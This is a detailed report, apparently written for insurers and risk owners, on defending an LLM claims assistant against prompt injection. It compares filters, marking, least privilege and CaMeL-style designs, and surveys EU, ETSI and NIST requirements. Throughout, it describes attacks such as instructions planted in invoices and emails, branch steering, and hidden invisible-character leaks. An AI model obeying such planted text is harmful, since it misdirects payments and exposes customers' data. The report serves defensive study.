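A vendor may have good reasons not to publish its attacks, but it can still describe how it tested. The insurer should also ask for permission to test the product inside its own application, with its own documents and payment tools, and to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Testers who adapt their attacks to the defences should know how those defences are designed and have enough time to revise the attacks. If the contract forbids such tests, the insurer will have to rely on an average success rate from someone else's scenarios.

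## What protective measures can and cannot promise

Even a well-measured success rate captures only part of the insurer's risk, because the loss also depends on what a successful attacker can do. Some protective measures, such as a filter on incoming email, make attacks less likely to succeed, while others, such as the $500 payment limit, restrict what an attacker can do after succeeding. Nobody can guarantee that the filter will catch the next attack, but the payment limit holds as long as the payment software works and the model cannot change the limit.

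### Training, marking and filtering

Developers can train a model to resist injections by showing it texts that contain them. One method, SecAlign, pairs a response that follows the user's request with one that follows the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer the first. Meta has trained a version of its Llama model this way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 long tasks, such as online shopping, that an agent could not fully plan in advance. Attacks succeeded in 9.0% of test cases against the trained version and 11.9% against the original. The training may help more than these figures suggest, because the original completed only 10% of the users' tasks, compared with 55% for the trained version, and may also have failed at some of the attackers' tasks that it tried to carry out.

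On AgentDojo, an older set of simpler tasks, attacks on the trained version succeeded only 1.9% of the time, so a good result on one test may not hold for harder tasks. This kind of training also requires access to the model's weights, so an insurer that rents its model has to rely on the resistance the provider has built in.

Marking is cheaper and works with any model. The application puts tags or unusual characters around outside text, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. The model can still ignore the marks, as it can any other label in its context. In tests by Li and colleagues, marking cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% for GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for Llama the rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9%. The researchers chose these older models partly because newer ones have probably seen the same attack in training.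 Marking can also make an agent less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o completed 83% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without marking and 72% with it.

A filter is a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model. Input filters look for injections or forbidden requests, and output filters look for private data or harmful answers. Filters that block known phrases are the weakest kind because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters that use a language model recognise more wordings, but an attacker can aim an injection at that model too, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

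Filters can also block legitimate work. Every AgentDyn task includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page that asks visitors to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a filter and none with ProtectAI's filter. Another filter, PromptGuard 2, did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. But it discards a whole document if it detects an injection, so the agent completed only 21% of its tasks during attacks. Even with this filter, 27% of the attacks succeeded. Claims emails also contain many harmless instructions, such as a request to pay the garage directly.

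A gentler filter removes only the suspicious passage. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built one that stopped every attack on GPT-4o in the AgentDojo test, while the agent still completed 74% of its ordinary tasks. They take this partly as a sign that the test's attacks are too weak. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on a small model let 28% through once the attacker could revise them.

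Even a filter with a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work, because attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 emails a year and 20 of them contain an injection. If its filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails, it will flag 18 attacks and about 1,000 honest emails, so roughly one flagged email in 57 will be an attack. Handlers who check the flagged emails may soon start releasing them unread. If the application rejects them automatically, about 1,000 honest emails will go unanswered.

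### Limiting what an attacker gains

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access that its job requires. It works regardless of the attacker's wording, but only if the permissions are narrow enough. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Text planted elsewhere makes the agent pay the same sum to a different account. A rule that allows the payment tool, or even one that limits payments to $100, would not stop this, so the permission also has to restrict who can be paid.

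Progent, a system from 2025, uses ordinary software to check each of an agent's actions against rules for the current task. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues with a small model, it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small-scale result, and tests of such systems against attackers who adapt are still scarce. Narrow rules also block legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. On AgentDyn, Progent reduced the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 52% to 25%.

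David C describes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's permissions. For example, a claimant may submit documents and ask about their own claim but may not approve a payment, so the assistant should not be able to approve one while it is reading a claimant's email.

The rule is awkward to apply when a file has several authors. A garage has no right to see a doctor's report, so an insurer that applied the rule strictly would never let the assistant read a garage's letter and a doctor's report in the same context. A more practical version would let it read both but send nothing out. The application must also identify who wrote each text. If a handler pastes a claimant's letter into the chat window, the application will probably treat the letter as the handler's words.

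### CaMeL, step by step

The rule is easier to enforce if the application decides what it will do before it reads any outside text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that restrict an agent once it has read untrusted text. In the simplest, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. An assistant built this way could open the right form for a customer but could not summarise a letter.

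CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows more complicated work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a short task in which an employee asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

1. One model, the planner, receives the employee's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the note.
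2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The planner never sees it.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the note goes out, the interpreter checks the action, the address and the tags against the organisation's rules, then allows or refuses it.

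If an outsider plants a request for the company's payroll in the channel, the second model may follow it, but it can only return a value for the address. The program has no step that opens the payroll, and nothing in the channel can add one.

The outsider could still make the second model return a false address. A rule against sending to any address found in the channel would stop this, but it would also block the legitimate note, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The organisation might therefore allow notes about meeting times without confirmation and require the employee to confirm the address for anything confidential.

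According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded, but the protected agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. The loss of usefulness seems to depend on the model. For the older GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues compiled figures of 54% with CaMeL and 83% without protection.

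It depends even more on the type of work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway, whereas all of AgentDyn's do. On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. A fixed plan would suit a small repair claim, which follows a predictable path, but not a serious injury claim, where each medical report may call for new questions.

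### False information inside an approved plan

A fixed plan controls which steps an agent takes, but outside text can still supply false information to those steps. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account details. The agent does what the user asked and pays the attacker, even if the invoice contains no instructions.

Outside text can also decide which branch of a plan the agent follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, and the adapted version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could lead the agent down a permitted branch to a malicious site. The claims assistant would have the same problem if its plan said to pay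 whenever an invoice is for accident damage. The brake invoice's line about the coverage check could make the second model answer yes, and the assistant would then pay without departing from its plan.

CaMeL's tags may not reveal that an outsider's text influenced a decision. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when such text determined which branch of the program set it. For example, if an invoice leads the program to choose "pay", that decision looks trustworthy because the value "pay" comes from the planner's own program.

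Newer designs try to close these gaps without losing as much useful work. SPA checks the entire plan before anything runs and rejects it if untrusted data would drive a sensitive action. This reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks also depend on outside data. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, can check in advance that steps come in the right order, such as an approval before a risky action. If a plan fails this check, the planner receives an example of what could go wrong and tries again.

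ToolFence derives permissions from the user's request instead of using a fixed plan. These permissions include where a payee's name must come from, and ordinary software checks every action against them. If a legitimate step lacks permission, a separate model reviews it. In tests by Li and colleagues on AgentDojo, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and reduced the share of tasks completed by 2 percentage points. On the tasks they timed, it took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. ToolFence would stop a message from replacing the account number on a bill, but it would not stop the agent from using a false number on the bill itself.

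An agent that has read untrusted text may be unable to do anything useful afterwards. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets the agent read such text in a temporary branch, which can return only a value from a fixed set. The agent completed between 64% and 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. An attacker could still make the branch return a permitted but wrong value, such as "accident damage" for worn brakes.

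How people phrase their requests also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action, as in "deal with this email". An attack is less likely to succeed when a handler asks for something specific, such as a list of the repairs on an invoice.

### When human approval and logs help

Human approval works best when requests are rare and the reviewer can compare them with something the model did not write. Li and colleagues note that in practice users accept the vast majority of permission requests. A handler who spends two minutes on each of 200 payments a day needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to review them. Sending the handler only the 20 most unusual payments would reduce that to 40 minutes, but the insurer would then depend on whatever selects them.

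A careful reviewer can also miss what the screen does not show. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could make an assistant hide private information in a draft email using invisible characters, so the reviewer would see an ordinary email and send it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built web pages with innocent-looking buttons whose real destinations appeared only in the page's code, so a check based only on a screenshot cannot tell where a click will lead.

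An attacker may have influenced the model's description of a request, so ordinary software should build the approval screen from the actual request, showing the payee, account and amount. It should also remove invisible characters. In APPA, an approval covers one exact action and expires once used. If the account number changes after a handler has approved a payment, the handler has to approve it again.

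Logs mostly help after an attack, but they can also give warning of one. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their wording, so failed tool requests may reveal an attack early. He recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. Somebody then has to review the records, and a payment of $480 to a genuine garage will not stand out. Finding the payment in a log also does not recover the money. Full logs contain customers' medical details, so the insurer has to restrict who can read them. If it uses a model to search the logs, an attacker can also target that model through text planted in an old email.

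### The NCSC's four headings

David C, writing for the NCSC, groups his advice under four headings. The first is awareness. Developers need to know about prompt injection, and security teams and risk owners need to know that no product will remove the risk. The second is secure design, which relies more on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do than on keeping malicious text out. The third, "make it harder", covers marking and similar techniques, and here he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The fourth is monitoring.

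He concludes that a model may be unsuitable for a use that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A risk owner can test for this by assuming that an attack has succeeded, working out the worst result that the other controls allow, and deciding whether the organisation could accept it. Suppose the insurer wanted the assistant to change the bank accounts that receive injured customers' monthly pensions, with nobody checking. One successful attack could leave a disabled customer without income, and the insurer might not notice for weeks. The insurer could handle these changes with a web form and a phone call instead of a model.

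### The claims assistant, redesigned

The original assistant reads strangers' emails, searches every customer's file, browses the web and approves payments, all in one context. In the redesign, the insurer divides this work among four components.

| Component | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Form-filling model | One email and its attachments | Fill in a form with numbers, dates and choices from lists |
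| Claims software, without a model | The form, the policy and a list of verified bank accounts | Check coverage and make payments within fixed limits |
| Price-lookup model | Garages' web pages | Return a price for a named part |
| Drafting model | One customer's file and the handler's question | Write a draft for the handler |

When the invoice for worn brakes arrives, the form-filling model has to choose a type of repair from a list. The form has no field for stating that the claim has passed a check. If the model chooses "worn parts", the claims software refuses payment because the policy excludes them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar design for screening CVs, in which a separate model reduces each CV to fixed fields. A sentence planted in a CV may still raise that candidate's score, but it cannot change how the system treats other candidates.

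The drafting model reads outside text, because customer files contain letters from garages and lawyers. It therefore has no web access and cannot send anything or make payments. It can open only the file that the handler has selected, and ordinary software fills in the recipient's address from the customer record. Letters from lawyers go to a handler in the original, without a summary.

The claims software pays only into accounts that staff have verified, up to $500 per claim and $5,000 per day in total. Under the old design, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails in one night, each claiming $499, could have taken $499,000. False claims could now obtain at most $5,000 a day, or $35,000 if nobody notices for a week, and the money would go to customers or garages that the insurer can identify.

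Some of the convenience is gone. Handlers have to process every claim that does not fit the form, and they can no longer ask one assistant to read a file and search the web. The risk owner would also have to accept these residual risks:

- The form-filling model may record worn brakes as accident damage, because someone misled it or because it made a mistake.
- A forged invoice for damage that never happened may pass every check, as it might with a human handler.
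- A draft or summary may leave out an important fact, and the handler may not look at the original.
- A draft may disclose the insurer's private notes on the customer, such as a suspicion of fraud, unless staff keep these notes in a separate system.
- A dishonest handler may misuse the chat window, and a tired one may approve a bad draft.
- An attacker may use up the daily limit, so that honest customers have to wait for a handler.
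- A malicious software package inside the claims software could bypass all of these limits.

### Matching measures to attacks

Defending against many attacks requires measures from both groups. The defenses listed for poisoned data and compromised software rely on the checks on data and suppliers described earlier.

| Attack | Makes success less likely | Limits the harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
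| Direct prompt injection | Training and filters | Giving the assistant only the user's own rights | Misleading or embarrassing replies |
| Indirect prompt injection | Training, marking and filters | Fixing the plan first; limits on payees and amounts | False information in permitted steps; incomplete summaries |
| Jailbreak | The provider's refusal training and filters | Restricting who can use the chat; closing accounts | Harmful answers to wordings nobody has blocked |
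| Misuse of an agent's permissions | Precise requests; less untrusted text | Least privilege; spending caps; approval of exact actions | Harm within the permitted limits |
| Poisoned memory | Recording the source of each note | Keeping bank details where the model cannot change them | False notes that look genuine |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Checks on training data and suppliers | The same limits on actions | Hidden behaviour that no test has triggered |
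| Compromised software | Fixed versions; a waiting period for new releases | Separate passwords and keys for each system | Malicious releases that nobody has discovered |
| Extraction of training data | Differential privacy | Keeping private records out of training | Memorised passages that testers missed |
| Extraction of system prompts or private documents | Output filters | Keeping secrets out of prompts; searching only files the user may see | Disclosure of the prompt's ordinary contents |
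| Copying a model | The provider's checks on accounts | Hiding the model's written reasoning | Slow copying through many accounts |
| Exhaustion of resources | Quotas for each sender | Limits on calls per claim and on daily spending | Delays for honest customers |

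## What laws and standards ask organisations to know and do about these attacks

Redesigning the claims assistant would cost the insurer money and make the assistant less convenient, so its managers will want to know which protections the law requires. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act deals with attacks, but it covers only "high-risk" systems and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4, on staff knowledge, covers every organisation that uses AI in its work and already applies, though legislators weakened it in July 2026. The most detailed requirements are in voluntary standards.

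Some of these laws and standards require controls, such as a limit on which files the assistant can open. Others concern what people understand, such as whether someone who handles invoices knows that an invoice can contain instructions to the assistant. An organisation can meet one kind of duty but not the other.

### Article 15 and prompt injection

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The technical measures must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, address data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

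This list does not name prompt injection. The Act describes inputs that make a model err as "adversarial examples or model evasion", terms that researchers used for things like the altered stop sign long before prompt injection appeared. A supplier could therefore argue that the list does not cover it.

The wording better supports the opposite view. The measures "shall include" those on the list, which suggests that the list is not complete. The line in the garage invoice is also an input designed to make the model make a mistake, and its author is an outsider who alters the assistant's output. The garage may send invoices, but nobody authorised it to change how the insurer checks coverage. This reading of the text is not official. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on this part of the Act, and they could settle the question.

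| Attack | Closest wording in Article 15(5) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data | Yes, by name |
| Backdoored model from a supplier | Manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training" | Yes, at least if someone trains the model further |
| Indirect prompt injection | Inputs designed to make the model err | Probably |
| Direct injection or jailbreak by a handler | The same, but a handler may not be an "unauthorised third party" | Uncertain |
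| Extraction of private information | Confidentiality attacks | Yes |
| Exhaustion of resources | Attempts to alter the system's performance | Probably |

Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system would have to explain why its measures suit the risk. That would be difficult if the system let a model that reads emails from strangers make large payments without any check. The article requires resilience, so the insurer does not have to stop every injection.

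Article 15 of the AI Act requires controls. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that the people who oversee those systems are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

### Which systems Article 15 covers, and from when

A claims assistant for car repairs is probably not high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which for insurance are risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the insurer used a model to set health premiums, Article 15 would cover it. In either case, data protection law applies to the personal information in customers' files.

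The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on a further delay if the standards are late again.

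Systems already in use get a further concession. If the insurer launched its health-pricing system in November 2027, Article 15 would apply only after a significant change to the system's design. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change. A risk owner should record the launch date and every later change, because the insurer may have to show which rules apply.

Companies will have two easier ways to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Once the EU publishes harmonised standards for the Act in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that companies following those standards comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, will also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act.

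### Article 4: a duty to support learning

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It binds providers, which develop AI systems or put their name on them, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. The insurer must comply whether or not its assistant is high-risk. Its duty covers employees and others who operate the system on its behalf, such as an outside claims-handling firm.

The original *EU AI Act* required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The Commission had proposed dropping the obligation, according to Mondaq. Legislators explain in the regulation's preamble that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

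This duty requires organisations to help people understand, but not to ensure that they do. An insurer that does nothing fails to comply, but one that runs a sensible course may comply even if some handlers learn little from it. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though according to Data Protection Report, enforcement depends on each country having set up its authority.

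The Act defines AI literacy to include awareness of AI's risks and the harm it can cause, though Article 4 does not mention attacks. Literacy measures must take into account people's knowledge and training and the context in which they use the system. A general talk on chatbots would be a poor fit for handlers who approve payments based on an assistant's summaries. Mondaq suggests role-specific training, internal guidance and regular awareness activities.

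### ETSI's baseline requirements

The European standards body ETSI covers attacks in far more detail. It published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and replaced it in December with a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal, and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart.

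The standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard. An insurer that follows it should therefore not assume that regulators will presume compliance with Article 15.

ETSI gives duties to "developers", who create or adapt a system, and to "system operators", who put it to use. The insurer is both, because it built its assistant around someone else's model. ETSI writes "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, which matters to anyone who claims to meet the standard.

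| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Include AI security in cybersecurity training and tailor it to each role; require all staff to keep up with AI threats | Send updates through several channels |
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Cover data poisoning and attacks that reveal training data |
| Testing | Test before deployment; repeat evaluations of models obtained from others | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
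| Human oversight | Where oversight is a control, build technical measures that make it work | Make outputs easy for people to assess |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the records for attacks and odd behaviour |
| Unsolved threats | Developers tell operators, who tell users | Describe the likely impact and what to do |
| Suppliers | Carry out due diligence | Ensure that the supplier follows the standard |

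As the row on logs shows, an organisation must keep records but is only advised to read them, so it could meet the requirements and still miss an attack. The standard is stricter about permissions. An AI system may have only the access to other systems that it needs for its function, and the organisation must assess the risk of that access. The original claims assistant, which could open every customer's file, probably had more access than the standard allows.

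ETSI's training requirements go further than Article 4's. Developers must be trained in secure design for AI, and the organisation must review its course regularly and update it when serious new threats appear. ETSI also requires every employee to keep up with the latest threats, which is ambitious, and many organisations may meet this requirement with a newsletter. ETSI does not require organisations to test what staff have learned.

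ETSI also expects risk owners to accept that "a higher level of risk will remain" even with controls in place, because system operators choose controls by weighing their cost against the organisation's tolerance for risk. To set that tolerance sensibly, a risk owner needs to know what an attack could still achieve.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the management of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it evaluate security along with other qualities such as fairness and privacy. The "govern" function calls for staff and partners to receive training in AI risk and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about it. A supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, covers prompt injection and data poisoning.

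NIST's newer Cyber AI Profile applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile's part on securing AI systems covers uses much like the claims assistant. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions customer service organisations that use AI for first contact with customers. According to KPMG (2026), the profile is also voluntary and is meant to be used with the two existing frameworks.

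The profile is still a draft. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing them in November. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order left legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*, so a contract that refers to AI does not need rewriting because of it.

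Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) warns that regulators and plaintiffs could use the profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. If a stolen medical report led to a lawsuit, the customer's lawyer might ask why the insurer had ignored well-known public guidance. An insurer that departs from the guidance should therefore write down its reasons.

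### Bank supervisors and model risk

Bank supervisors asked for informed scrutiny of models long before chatbots. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have them validated independently and subject them to "effective challenge", by which they meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made.

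That expectation covers both controls and understanding. Validation is a control, but it achieves little if the people doing it don't understand what might go wrong or lack the authority to delay a launch.

The 2011 guidance was written for banks and models that turn data into numerical estimates, such as forecasts of loan losses. It dealt mainly with errors and misuse, and an assistant that drafts letters does not fit its definition of a model well. A bank should check what its supervisor has since issued on generative AI. The insurer can still apply the idea by having someone outside the project team ask what would happen if a garage wrote a false coverage check into an invoice.

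### Who at the insurer needs to know what

The following breakdown applies Article 4 and ETSI's requirements to the claims assistant by setting out what different staff at an insurer need to know. None of these texts includes such a breakdown.

| Who | What they need to know | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers, including contractors | Documents can carry instructions to the assistant, and summaries can leave things out | Training based on realistic claims; suspicious documents that handlers have reported |
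| Developers | Whose text reaches the model and which actions its output can trigger | A list of tools and permissions, with a reason for each; a record of changes to the system prompt |
| Security team | How to recognise an attack in the logs and shut the assistant down | Notes from log reviews; the results of an incident exercise |
| Purchasing staff | What the supplier tested and which threats it has not solved | The due diligence file; contract terms on notice of model changes |
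| Risk owner | The worst loss that the controls allow | A signed and dated decision that lists the residual risks |

For a high-risk system, an auditor would also want documentation of the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports on how it performs under difficult conditions. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists all of these. If the insurer is the provider, it also needs a written agreement with the model's supplier on what information and technical access it will receive.

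Attendance lists and written policies are weak evidence on their own, because they don't show that handlers understood the course or that anyone follows the policy. An auditor can learn more by following a single control from the person who relies on it to the software that enforces it. In the redesigned system, the auditor could ask the risk owner for the most that false claims could cost in one day, then check the limit in the payment software and the record of a test that tried to exceed it. A risk owner who answers $500 instead of the correct $5,000 has confused the limit for one claim with the limit for the day, and has accepted a risk ten times as large as they thought.

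## Do risk managers need to understand how models work?

A risk owner can learn the payment limits by heart without knowing anything about the model behind them. People who think that is not enough could argue as follows:

1. Whoever accepts a risk must be able to judge how likely a loss is, how large it could be and what would reduce it.
2. For language models, those judgements depend on facts that ordinary security experience gets wrong.
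3. Specialists and checklists cannot fully supply those facts.

If all three premises are true, risk owners need to understand these systems well enough to predict roughly what an attack could do and to notice when a supplier's claim doesn't fit how the systems work. There is a reasonable objection to each premise, and together the objections reduce how much a risk owner has to learn.

### Boards oversee aircraft without knowing aerodynamics

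An insurer's risk owner could leave the claims assistant to experts, as directors in other industries do with products they don't fully understand. Airline directors approve the purchase of aircraft without being able to calculate the stress on a wing, and hospital directors answer for the use of medicines whose chemistry they could not explain. Both rely on independent assurance from regulators, who examine aircraft designs and drug trial results before anyone sells the product.

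Assurance works well for aircraft because the regulator examines the same design the airline will fly, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it. Investigators publish what they learn from accidents. Metal fatigue also does not change in response to inspections.

The claims assistant meets few of these conditions. Its provider may replace the model within months, and no outsider has tested the insurer's combination of model, files and payment software. Public databases record few attacks, and attackers change their methods when a defence stops them. An owner who relies on a test report therefore has to judge whether it covers the system the insurer runs. If independent bodies tested complete applications against attackers who adapt, and repeated the tests after every change, the owner could rely on the results much as an airline does.

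Airlines also face attackers, and they use both passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. A director can see why the door matters if screening fails without knowing any aerodynamics. Similarly, a person accepting the risk of a claims assistant needs to understand why a second safeguard matters if the first fails, which takes much less knowledge than the science of how models work.

### Treating the model as untrusted

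The evidence that security experience can mislead is mainly David C's observation of professionals he has met, not a measurement. He says many but not all courses for developers of AI systems cover the attack. If companies build models into most of their applications without designing for the attack, he thinks a wave of breaches may follow, like the one SQL injection caused.

A security engineer might object that nobody needs to know why a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". The insurer can assume that an attacker may control the model's output, then apply familiar controls such as narrow permissions and spending limits. This objection is strong because it is close to David C's own advice to rely on safeguards outside the model, and because the redesigned claims assistant depends mostly on such controls.

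However, someone has to decide how far the distrust should go, and habits from other software can lead them to stop too early.

| Ordinary assumption | Where it works | Where it fails in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An update closes a known flaw | Most software flaws | A new model may resist more injections, but the weakness remains |
| Records in our own database are safe to process | Software that only stores or displays them | A garage's letter in the customer file can change what the assistant does |
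| An attacker has to break in | Stolen passwords and malware | A claimant sends a document to an address the insurer advertises |
| A program's report is a reliable record of what it read | A payroll calculation | A footnote can keep a deadline out of a summary |

An engineer who knew only the rule "do not trust the model" might limit payments but still let handlers rely on the model's summaries. Strict controls also make a product less useful, so the claims department will ask for exceptions. The risk owner has to decide on those requests and needs to know what each control prevents to do so sensibly.

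### Which knowledge lasts

Technical knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly, which is a good reason to leave much of it to specialists. A manager who learned in 2025 that Google's models were the easiest to hijack, and still believed it at the end of 2026, would have been badly wrong.

Research on company boards shows the same problem over a longer period. In 2019, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched directors' biographies for 275 words and phrases that suggested digital knowledge. Woerner reports in *Digitally Savvy Boards* that 24% of large US companies had at least three directors who qualified as digitally savvy, and that those companies outperformed others in their industries. When the researchers used the same list in 2024, 72% of companies had at least three, and the link with financial performance had disappeared.

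Other facts have stayed true. Models processed instructions and data as one sequence of tokens in 2022, when prompt injection got its name, and they still do. A risk owner can learn this once and ask specialists for current figures when a decision comes up. If developers ever build models that keep instructions and data separate, the specialists will have to tell the risk owner.

A checklist can remind the owner to ask a vendor about adaptive attacks, but someone still has to judge the answer. A vendor that ran ten old attacks and one that hired skilled testers for a month could both tick a box marked "tested for prompt injection". A specialist can tell which testing was more thorough, but may have built the system or work for the company selling it. The specialist also isn't responsible for deciding how much money the insurer can afford to lose.

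### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Training may not teach risk owners how models work, even if they would benefit from knowing. The best evidence on security training is about phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or reveal a password.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of a large Californian healthcare organisation. It ran for eight months in 2023, and the results appeared in 2025. The organisation sent every employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. It had randomly assigned the employees to five groups, which differed in what people saw if they clicked the link:

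- an error page, with no training (the control group)
- a page of general advice
- an interactive exercise with questions about an example email
- a page of advice about the email they had just clicked on
- an interactive exercise about that email.

On average across the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked. The rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. With so many employees, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

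All employees also had to take an annual online security course, so this part of the study had no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had completed the course and how often they clicked.

The results were weak partly because people paid little attention. More than half of the training sessions that followed a click ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't complete it. The exercise itself may have helped. If the difference arose only because careful people are more likely to finish training, those who finished the pages of advice would probably also have done better than those who closed them, but they didn't.

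The trial covered one organisation and measured only clicks, not how quickly employees reported suspicious emails. An earlier randomised study of 14,000 employees at a different organisation also found no benefit from such training. But in a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, cited by Ho and colleagues, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, though they may also have spent more on other protections.

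These results apply fairly directly to claims handlers. Spotting a planted instruction in one of many invoices is much like spotting a phishing email, so the insurer should not rely on handlers catching it after a course. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may get more from technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

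The trial is weaker evidence about risk owners. An employee with dozens of other emails to handle decides in a few seconds whether to click. A risk owner makes a few large decisions a year and can spend days on each and consult specialists. Training for employees has to change a habit, while a risk owner needs to know certain facts at a time that is usually known in advance.

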